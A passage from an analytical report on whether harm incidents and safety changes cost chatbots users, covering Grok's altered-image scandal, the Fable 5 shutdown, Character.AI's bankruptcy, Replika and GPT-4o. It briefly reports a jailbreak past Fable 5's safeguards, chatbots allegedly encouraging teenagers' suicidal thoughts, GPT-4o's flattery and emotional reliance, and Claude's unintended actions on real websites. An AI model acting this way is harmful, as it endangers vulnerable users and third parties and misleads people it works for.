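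Reuters also cites Apptopia but gives a different rise for Grok, from 14 to 17.8 percent, apparently because its figures leave out other chatbots. Its shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100 percent. Fortune gives Apptopia's January shares of the whole market as 45.3 percent for ChatGPT and 25.2 percent for Gemini. Dividing Grok's 15.2 percent by the total for these three apps gives 17.7 percent, close to the Reuters figure.

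Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for Grok's growth. But Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) found that the share of Grok's American users who also used X fell from 63 to 46 percent over three quarters, which suggests that many newcomers came from elsewhere. They may have learned from news coverage that Grok would make images its rivals refused to make. Grok's audience was already growing before the scandal, so it is uncertain how much of January's rise came from people who wanted the images.

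Grok's downloads fell after X restricted the feature, which supports that explanation. They dropped from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data that Social Media Today cites from the Wall Street Journal. By then X had limited some of Grok's functions to paying users. April's total is about 280,000 downloads a day, well below the 500,000 a day before the scandal, although the two numbers come from different firms.

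Use of Grok fell later than downloads did. Similarweb estimates in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) show its daily app users dropping from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April. Blacker's *GenAI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026), published in July, reports that Grok's American daily users had fallen 28.2 percent since April and that its market share was 8.7 percent in June. That share is not directly comparable with December's 12.0 percent because Apptopia had since added Meta AI, which held 15 percent of the market in June. Without Meta AI, Grok's June share would have been about 10.2 percent, still lower than before the scandal.

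The delay makes disgust an unlikely main cause of the decline. People who objected to the images could have stopped using the free app in January, but Grok's worldwide use rose 56 percent in the first quarter. Apptopia found that casual users were leaving while frequent ones stayed, which would also happen if people who came for the novelty lost interest or met the new paywall. Several top engineers had also left xAI by March, and Musk said the company needed rebuilding.

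The people harmed were mostly not Grok's customers. A woman whose photograph a stranger altered had no Grok subscription to cancel, and Kantrowitz reports that 82 percent of Grok's weekly users were male. She could leave X, but X's daily users in the US rose 6 percent in the first quarter from the quarter before. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Market pressure works poorly against externalities because the customers who could leave are getting what they want. xAI may have lost more users because of the safeguards than because of the scandal. An xAI executive told staff in February that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, and compared this favourably with Google's count for its own image tool.

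### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Claude's best-known incident of 2026 was a government order that involved no demonstrated harm to users. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after the government relaxed the controls, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

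The Next Web wrote in late June that the clash seemed to have helped Claude with consumers. Its card data can't support this because they end in mid-May, about four weeks before the shutdown. The article also reports that demand for Claude courses on DataCamp, an education website, had grown 18-fold in the previous 30 days. About half of that period came before the order, and people who sign up for a course don't necessarily pay for Claude.

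Claude was growing quickly before June, which makes any effect of the shutdown harder to detect. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which covers the months to May, reports that Claude's daily app users in the United States had grown by 1,100 percent since the start of the year. Nelson (2026), in *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%*, estimates that downloads had already fallen from 20 million in April to 18 million in May, while app store revenue reached a record $92 million. A further fall in downloads in June would therefore not necessarily be due to the shutdown.

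SocialPeta's *Top Mobile Apps with Maximum Downloads in June 2026* (2026) estimates that Claude's app revenue rose 40 percent from May to June, but its ChatGPT estimate is so far off that there is little reason to trust the one for Claude. The same page puts ChatGPT's revenue from Apple's store alone at $2.64 billion. At $20 each, that would take 132 million subscribers, more than the roughly 100 million paying users that OpenAI announced in December across all payment methods.

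YipitData's receipt panel provides better evidence. Of the people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, about 92 percent were still paying for Claude on 30 June, the day before Fable returned. The figure could miss some late-June cancellations, because those subscribers may not have reached the end of their billing month. It still makes a mass departure during the shutdown very unlikely, at least among people who had already paid for both products.

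Apptopia found that ChatGPT's share of American daily users rose in June for the first time in eleven months, even though its number of users fell by 1.7 percent. Grok's decline is enough to explain the rise, even if no users left Claude. If ChatGPT had 40 percent of the market in May, and every app except ChatGPT and Grok kept the same number of users in June, Grok's fall from 10.6 to 8.7 percent of the market would have raised ChatGPT's share to about 40.5 percent.

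Subscribers also had reasons to stay. Most had signed up before Fable existed, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Those who subscribed during the three days when Fable was available were the most likely to feel cheated. An analyst with card records could compare their renewals with those of people who had joined a month earlier. But the three-day subscribers' first renewals came due around 9 to 12 July, just after Anthropic had planned to make Fable available only through separately purchased credits. Anthropic postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), but the announcement alone could have led people to cancel.

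A safety measure may also have driven customers away from Anthropic. To catch jailbreaks, the company introduced a rule that it must keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, and it admitted in June that the rule carried "real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists the rule among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The disclosure's effect on user numbers is unknown. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown came before the disclosure, and the company has not reported fourth-quarter revenue. Ordinary users would have had little reason to feel threatened, because the actions happened during the company's own work and affected other people's websites.

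### What a proper comparison would need

A difference-in-differences analysis of the Raine case could compare households with and without teenagers, and compare ChatGPT with Gemini within each group. The following figures are invented.

| Households using the chatbot each week | Before the lawsuit | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, with teenagers | 50% | 47% | −3 points |
| ChatGPT, without teenagers | 40% | 41% | +1 point |
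| Gemini, with teenagers | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Gemini, without teenagers | 25% | 25% | 0 points |

ChatGPT did 4 points worse among households with teenagers than among other households. This comparison removes the effect of GPT-5's launch, as long as both kinds of household felt the same about the new model. Gemini also did 2 points worse among households with teenagers, perhaps because schools had started to restrict chatbots. Subtracting that leaves a 2-point loss specific to ChatGPT. If the lawsuit instead made parents wary of every chatbot, Gemini's loss would be part of the lawsuit's effect, and ChatGPT's loss from the lawsuit would be the full 4 points.

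Comparing age groups is a cruder version of the same test. In February 2026, 61 percent of American adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19 percent of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). If Pew repeats the question, analysts could see whether use changed differently among adults old enough to have teenage children. Changes at smaller services are harder to detect in surveys. Pew found that 6 percent of adults used Claude, which would be 300 people in a survey of 5,000. If an incident drove away one in 20 of them, only 15 people in the sample would have left.

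For Grok, an analyst could compare countries where the scandal got different amounts of press coverage, excluding those that blocked the app. Following only people who already used Grok in early December would also help, because new users in January could mask the loss of regular users who left in protest.

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they had heard of these incidents and then tracked their chatbot use. Such a survey still couldn't isolate the incidents' effect, since people who follow AI news probably use more chatbots and switch between them more readily than others do. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants an account of an incident and recording everyone's chatbot use for several months.

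### Whether it matters who is harmed

Users may plausibly react less to harm done to strangers or vulnerable people than to a threat to their own data or values, though none of the evidence on these incidents tests this directly. An adult who asks ChatGPT for recipes may not feel at risk from the failures alleged in the Raine case. Responsibility is also in dispute. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier troubles, and in Grok's case some people may blame the users who asked for the images. Quitting would not undo the harm, whereas people worried about their own data can quit to stop sharing more of it. The users most at risk may be the least likely to leave if they depend on the chatbot for emotional support.

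The Facebook study by Schlackl and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support, because people who learned that they were victims became less willing to stay than people who were not affected. But the boycotts of Uber and ChatGPT count against a simple version of it. Most people who deleted Uber were not taxi drivers or travellers caught by the ban, and most who deleted ChatGPT had no reason to expect the Pentagon to target them. They were acting on behalf of other people, and they took more business away from the companies than any privacy controversy at an AI company is known to have done.

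Those protesters may have seen the company's conduct as a choice that violated their values, while a chatbot's harmful answer can look like a malfunction. They also had an obvious alternative in Lyft, which had publicly opposed the travel ban, or Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. After the Raine lawsuit, no rival had clearly shown that its chatbot was safer for a teenager in distress. If users' decisions to leave depend more on the alternative than on who was harmed, a company that could prove its product was safer might win customers after the next death, even though earlier deaths seem to have led few people to switch.

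An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign each participant to read one of three equally long news stories, about a company leaking data, contributing to a stranger's death or signing an unpopular contract. Half of each group would also read that a rival had behaved better. Participants would then choose between a free month with the company and one with the rival, and the researchers would record which service they were still using when the month ended. Unlike a survey answer, the choice would affect which service participants received, but the experiment would leave out the friends and campaigners who persuade people to join a boycott.

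## Character.AI: deaths of young users, lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI is the clearest case of a consumer AI company that failed after incidents of harm, but a loss of users did not cause the failure. Families blamed its chatbots for their children's deaths, states investigated it, and its operator, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its monthly revenue roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, even though it probably lost millions of users. It failed mainly because running the chatbots cost more than users brought in, and the lawsuits made it harder to find investors who would cover the difference.

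### Growth before and after the first lawsuit

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users design chatbot characters, often based on anime heroes or celebrities, and hold long conversations with them. In 2023 investors put $150 million into the company at a $1 billion valuation. *Character.AI in Talks to Raise Funding as Meta Platforms Tests Rival* reports that the company was discussing another round four months later, partly to pay for the computing power its popularity required. Both founders returned to Google in 2024.

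That October, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The case led several states to open investigations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Other families later sued after their teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

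People kept downloading the app after Garcia's lawsuit. Appfigures' *How Big is Character AI* (2024), published the month of the lawsuit, estimated 35 million downloads since May 2023, about 71 percent of them, or roughly 25 million, from Google's store. About 13 months later, Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* put the Google total at over 50 million. The app gained at least 25 million Google downloads in that period, or about 1.9 million a month. By Appfigures' estimates, the rate had been about 0.8 million a month in the first half of 2024 and 2.8 million that summer.

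These figures come from different sources, and Google's store shows only broad ranges, so the true total could have been well above 50 million. They don't show whether downloads would have grown faster without the lawsuit, or how many existing users left. But they make it unlikely that the publicity stopped new people from trying the app.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI released several safety updates after legal action and press reports, but experts still rated the app unsafe for minors, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The chief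 executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, accepted that "some users will churn", according to Coinlive.

The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a complaint that minors could still use other features of the app after the change, including a new one called Stories. The restriction worked only when the company correctly identified someone as a minor.

In January 2026 the company and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. Kentucky sued the company and its founders that month, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that other states had tried to negotiate safety terms with the company but failed to reach agreement before it filed for bankruptcy.

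### Users, revenue and costs in the court filings

The best evidence on what went wrong is a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive who led the company through bankruptcy. Adams reported about 12 million monthly users and average use of about 120 minutes a day, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Using the app that long every day would add up to 3,600 minutes a month, about 17 times the 215 minutes that people spend on ChatGPT.

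The table compares Adams's figures with mid-2025 estimates from *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, by the market-data firm Sacra. The computing costs are monthly averages for 2025 and for January to August 2026. They come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes them from 404 Media's reporting on the declaration.

| | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
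| Monthly users | About 20 million | About 12 million |
| Monthly revenue | About $2.5 million | $5.3 million (August) |
| Revenue per user | 12.5 cents | 44 cents |
| Monthly computing cost | $10 million | $7.0 million |
| Computing cost per user | 50 cents | 58 cents |

The fall from 20 to 12 million users is uncertain, because the two numbers may not count users in the same way. Coinlive gave 28 million in late 2025, which would make the fall larger. Rijo notes that Adams did not say whether the 12 million dated from before or after the restriction on minors. The number is more likely from after the restriction, since Adams signed the declaration in October 2026 and described the app's current audience.

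If most of the computing went into answering messages, the average user cost the company more than they brought in, by about 14 cents a month in 2026. Losing an average user would therefore have slightly reduced the company's losses. Only losing a subscriber or a heavy viewer of advertisements would clearly have hurt it, so Character.AI had little market incentive to be careful.

### Whether distrust drove users away

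Paying customers did not leave in large numbers. Adams reported that subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and credited marketing among other efforts. At the $9.99 monthly price that Sacra gives, $2.8 million equals about 280,000 subscribers. PPC Land, the site Rijo runs, had reported about 139,000 in December 2024, two months after Garcia's lawsuit. The estimate of 280,000 is rough because it ignores app-store fees and any discounts, but the errors would have to be very large for the number of subscribers to have fallen.

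The total number of users fell, but the timing doesn't fit a reaction to the first death. The app still had about 20 million monthly users nine months after the lawsuit. The decline came later, when the company was also changing the product. It introduced advertisements in mid-2025, restricted minors that autumn and added in-app purchases in early 2026. To save money, it also moved to cheaper chips and adapted open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own.

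Some users blamed those changes for the decline. The blog RoboRhythms attributes a loss of 8 million users to a model called Pipsqueak 2 and lists other model changes and usage caps in 2026. The blog is a weak source for the number, but people who spend hours with a character are likely to notice when a new model makes it behave differently. Coinlive's headline about "mass departures" is also weak evidence, because the same article reported that the user base had surged.

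The declaration doesn't rule out distrust. Some parents probably deleted the app after hearing about the lawsuits, and new users could have replaced their children. To measure the effect of distrust, an analyst would need the company's records of when each adult user joined and left, because the age restriction did not apply to adults. The analyst could then compare adult departures in the weeks after each lawsuit with departures from a similar companion app that had not been sued.

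### How many users the age restriction removed

The age restriction probably explains part of the fall in users. Kentucky's complaint cites company records of 21.6 million American accounts created by March 2025, including 2.1 million (just under 10 percent) whose owners had declared an age under 18. If the same share of the 20 million monthly users were minors and all of them left, the company would have lost about 2 million users, a quarter of the estimated decline.

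The true share of minors must have been higher, because children can lie about their age. Appfigures saw the jump in downloads in summer 2024 as a sign that children made up a large part of the audience. But a child who had claimed to be an adult would have lost access only if the company discovered the lie. The restriction could explain the whole decline only if 40 percent of users were minors whom the company identified, and all of them gave up the app, including Stories.

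The restriction can't have started the company's financial problems. PYMNTS reports in *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* that executives were already considering a sale in August 2025, two months before they announced the restriction. Revenue also kept growing afterwards, although advertising revenue might have been higher if minors could still chat.

### Legal costs and the missing investors

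Legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but can't explain it alone. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million a month even without legal bills.

Its actual loss was about $8 million to $9 million a month. That leaves roughly $4 million to $5 million for everything else, such as marketing, app-store fees, safety work and lawyers, so legal costs were at most about half of the loss, and probably much less. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its legal costs enormous, but that its business would have been unsustainable even without them.

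The losses also began before the first lawsuit. In 2024 the company spent an average of $13.8 million a month on computing, 23 times its subscription revenue that January. At that rate, the $150 million it raised in 2023 would have paid for less than 11 months of computing.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by discouraging investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive by raising more from investors. In August 2025 Character.AI was in talks to raise a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. At its 2026 rate of loss, $300 million would have lasted almost three years. Instead, according to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would survive.

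Investors also had commercial reasons to stay away. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* explains that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer similar characters cheaply or for free because they profit from their other products. Character.AI had to cover its costs from subscriptions and advertisements. An investor in 2025 would have seen a company that spent four times its revenue on computing, and the lawsuits may only have confirmed a decision to stay out.

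OpenAI faces dozens of similar lawsuits, but its annualised revenue is nearly 800 times Character.AI's roughly $64 million. It can therefore manage the kind of legal expenses that threaten Character.AI's existence.

Adams's account needs some caution because Adams is a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, and wrote the declaration to support a sale. A company facing claims over children's deaths would also rather blame expensive technology than its own conduct. But the spending figures are sworn and match the pattern Sacra described before the bankruptcy. They suggest that weak revenue and high computing costs were the main cause, made worse by the legal trouble. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company, which had more than $50 million in debt, also told the court that high development costs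 had caused its failure.

### The fight over selling users' chats

Because the company was bankrupt, it could sell its users' conversations along with its other assets. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general listed the data it held, including chats and audio calls in which people had disclosed mental-health problems. They wanted any buyer to stop using chats for training beyond what users had agreed to, and all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale.

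The main legal dispute was about what Character.AI had promised. Its privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the states believed an auction would break that promise. The company argued that its policy already allowed it to transfer data along with the business. This matters because bankruptcy law requires a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court, only if a company has promised not to transfer its users' data.

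The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman in late October. The judge did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

On 16 November the company signed a $10 million sale contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm that had existed for three days. The price was a minimum that other bidders could beat. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract required a court order allowing users' chats to be transferred without their further consent, and that Character.AI's own privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for after the sale.

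Eight days later, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), they objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could pass the chats to a new owner without telling anyone. The data included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the bid included $24.7 million in cash and that the buyer belongs to Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund. Disney, which had told Character.AI in 2025 to stop using its characters, won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The two bids totalled about 5 percent of Character.AI's 2023 valuation. The court scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and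 8 December.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move so that users could keep their accounts and characters, and that no accounts of under-18s would transfer. Like the chat restriction, this exclusion misses children whom Character.AI misclassified as adults. The states believe there are many of them because the company did not check ages adequately from 2022 to 2025, and their chats could still go to the buyer.

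### Whether users deleted their chats

The sale was a good test of whether worries about data change people's behaviour, because the chats were often intimate, the buyer was unknown, there was a deadline, and users knew what they could do about it. On the day of the bankruptcy, the company reminded them in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that they could delete their accounts or export their data. News sites also published instructions, including Reyes's *Character.AI Chat Auction* (2026).

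Neither the company nor the states appear to have published how many accounts or chats users deleted. The auction price is only weak evidence that deletions were limited. It more than tripled in just over two weeks while the states' objections were in the news, and a buyer who wanted to keep running the app would probably have paid less if a large share of users had been deleting their accounts. But competition between bidders could have raised the price anyway, and the buyer may have valued the brand or the technology more than the users.

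Many users had a strong reason to keep their accounts, because deleting them would remove the characters and conversations they had built up, which no rival app could replace. Some may have kept using the chatbot but stopped telling it private things.

The company could still measure the reaction with its own records. The states' warning in late November concerned American accounts, so an analyst could compare deletions in the United States with deletions elsewhere, before and after the warning. Comparing October with September would be less useful, because the company announced the bankruptcy, warned that the app might shut down and reminded users how to delete their accounts, all in one post. Some people may have left because they expected the service to disappear.

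## Replika and GPT-4o: when users objected to safety changes

A company can also lose users by making its chatbot safer. Character.AI's chief executive accepted that some people would leave when the company barred minors from open-ended chat, and users of two other services protested more loudly. In 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. In 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a warm and often flattering style. Some users of each service said they were grieving for a friend or partner. Both companies partly reversed their changes, OpenAI within days and Replika after seven weeks, but no published figure shows that many people stopped paying.

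### Why Replika changed its chatbots

Replika's users design a companion and choose whether it acts as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. About half of them have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). In early 2023, basic conversation was free, and a subscription for $20 a month or about $70 a year added features such as voice calls and erotic role-play.

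On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing data on users in Italy. According to the order (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*), the app did not check users' ages, gave children unsuitable replies and did not block users who said they were minors. The order did not require Luka to end erotic role-play for adults.

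Replika's chatbots nevertheless began refusing sexual conversation worldwide at almost the same time. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a response to the order. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reports that Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the order or investors had influenced the decision and said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had emphasised sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed his claim that Replika lured users with promises of sex, and Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company. If Rodichev was right, Replika removed something that people were paying for.

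### How many subscribers Replika lost

The protest is well documented. De Freitas and colleagues, a team led from Harvard Business School, used software to classify 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 in Replika's Reddit communities.

| | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
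| Posts with language about poor mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The negative share of posts rose by 12 percentage points more than it had over the same dates in 2022, so the time of year can't explain the change. The negative mood lasted nearly a month and may have continued after the data end on 28 February.

Replika told Reuters in March that it had 250,000 paying subscribers. Even if 321 different subscribers wrote the posts about refunds, they would be 0.13 percent of that total. Many dissatisfied customers never post on Reddit, though, and some of those who mentioned refunds may have kept paying.

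By July the company had 500,000 paying subscribers, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). If both company figures are right, the number doubled in four months. That makes a lasting collapse very unlikely, but Replika could still have lost subscribers because of the change. The company published no January figure to compare with the March count, so a fall in February would not show. Interest in chatbots was also surging after ChatGPT's launch, and new customers could have replaced the ones who left. Anyone who cancelled an annual plan in February might still have counted as a subscriber in July.

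On 24 March Replika let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. The next day Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). Since about half of users were in romantic relationships, most of those users had not switched back. But the figure covers only about a day, and people who had already deleted the app probably hadn't heard the news. Replika did not offer erotic role-play to newer users, and it launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic and sexual relationships.

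Replika could measure the loss by comparing subscribers who had made their chatbot a romantic partner with those who had made it a friend, before and after February. This would understate the loss if the change also upset subscribers in the friend group, and some free users complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

### Why users called it a loss

In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, and only a family member ranked higher. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand, but the users expected to be about as disappointed at losing it as at losing a favourite app. The researchers recruited both groups from online Replika communities, with the chief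 executive's help for the second, so the participants were probably more devoted than the average user.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Among those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them, mourning averaged 51 points, or 39 if the company also let them return to the old version. Among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, the option to return raised mourning from 8 to 16 points, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

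Users can also feel a sense of loss when a companion improves. In another experiment, people imagined that their companion had become more capable and was now in love with hundreds of other users. Their mourning averaged 40 points, compared with 14 when nothing changed, although they agreed that the new version was technically better. All these results concern imagined events, and none of the studies recorded cancellations.

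### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025 and removed the old model for most users. It promoted GPT-5 as its most advanced model, so the replacement was not mainly a safety measure. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes safety as part of the background. In April OpenAI had undone an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. Later in August it listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

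After the protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In late September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. This was more clearly a safety change than the move to GPT-5, and it applied to people who were paying partly to keep GPT-4o.

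On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's supporters wanted. OpenAI did not mention flattery, emotional reliance or the lawsuits over users' suicides in the announcement. Wu notes that an OpenAI staff member had called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned in a since-deleted post on X, but one employee's opinion doesn't establish the company's reason for retiring the model.

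The 0.1 percent of users who chose GPT-4o each day probably amounted to between 250,000 and 900,000 people, depending on whether the figure is a share of ChatGPT's roughly 250 million daily users or its more than 900 million weekly users. Only paying customers could normally choose the model, so these people were roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent of OpenAI's 50 million individual subscribers. At $20 a month each, OpenAI would have lost between $60 million and $216 million a year if they had all left, less than 1 percent of its revenue target for 2026. Losing people who used GPT-4o only occasionally would add to the total.

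OpenAI retired GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon deal, so the retirement is another possible cause of the rise in ChatGPT's churn that spring. But the rise was about 18 more departures per 1,000 users, and only about one in 1,000 users chose GPT-4o each day. Even if everyone who chose it had left, that would not explain most of the rise.

OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could keep using it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. OpenAI gave subscribers longer notice of later retirements, with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

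### What the #Keep4o posts can show

GPT-4o's supporters protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026) examined the first days of the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, and Wu followed the protest for eight months.

| | Lai | Wu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
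| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Who classified the posts | Two researchers | An AI model, GPT-4o mini |
| Measure of cancellations | None | None |

Lai found signs of emotional attachment, such as calling GPT-4o a friend or a source of comfort, in about 27 percent of posts. Thirteen percent showed practical dependence, including a post by someone who used the model as a partner in a creative business. About 6 percent showed both. Users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language about being forced to switch, 52 percent also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. With only 31 posts in the first group, the size of that gap is uncertain.

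In Wu's larger collection, about 40 percent of the posts clear enough to classify gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a specific demand, 21 percent wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse interventions in the model's behaviour, such as safety mechanisms, switching emotional conversations to another model, and other restrictions. This is the most direct evidence that some of the protest was about safety changes as well as the loss of a favourite model. The percentages are approximate. An AI classified the posts, and Wu had so far checked only its classifications of the reasons, using 200 posts. Its agreement with a human researcher was moderate to good.

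Few people wrote about leaving. Only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, a category that also included other ways to access GPT-4o. Lai also found few accounts of users switching to a rival, and suggests that users saw GPT-4o's personality as inseparable from OpenAI. Unlike Uber customers, who could get much the same ride from Lyft, these users could not get GPT-4o from a competitor.

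The hashtag also makes departures look rare, because it attracted people who wanted OpenAI to bring something back, and anyone who cancelled and lost interest would have stopped posting. The number of posts overstates the number of people, since the accounts Wu studied averaged about ten posts each. Those 6,270 accounts were at most 2.5 percent of the 250,000 or more people who chose GPT-4o each day.

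Attachment to ChatGPT also seems weaker than attachment to companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts that found more sadness and more talk of total loss in response to Replika's change than to the move to GPT-5. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship, including acquaintances and strangers.

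### The Chai experiment

Protests involve people who already use a product. To test how safety affects new users, a company can give them different versions at random and count how many return. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk et al., 2023) describes such a test at Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. The researchers worked for the company.

The researchers divided new users into groups, gave each group one of five chatbots, and measured retention 30 days after sign-up. All five chatbots used GPT-J, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on novels. A separate program estimated the probability that each of 10,000 replies was offensive, and the safety score is 100 percent minus the average probability.

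| Version | Safety score | 30-day retention, relative to the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on novels (the baseline) | 50.5% | |
| Also trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' suggested edits, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' suggested edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a filter for unsafe messages | 62.2% | +34.5% |

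If 10 percent of the baseline group returned, for example, about 13.5 percent of the group with the filter did.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of safety improves retention, but their results are mixed. The last two versions differ only in the filter, which raised retention by about 5 percent (1.345 ÷ 1.276). However, the version trained without unsafe edits had about 5 percent lower retention than the version trained with them (1.206 ÷ 1.276). Users may have liked the unsafe material, or the chatbot may have learned less from the smaller set of edits. The least safe version also retained more people than three safer ones. Learning from users' edits may therefore have mattered more than safety.

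The paper doesn't give the number of users in each group, the actual retention rates or any margins of error. If 10 percent of the baseline group returned, the company would have needed about 37,500 people in each group to detect the filter's effect reliably. With 1,000 in each, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The paper also has an "X" in place of the average reply length, which suggests the researchers never finished it.

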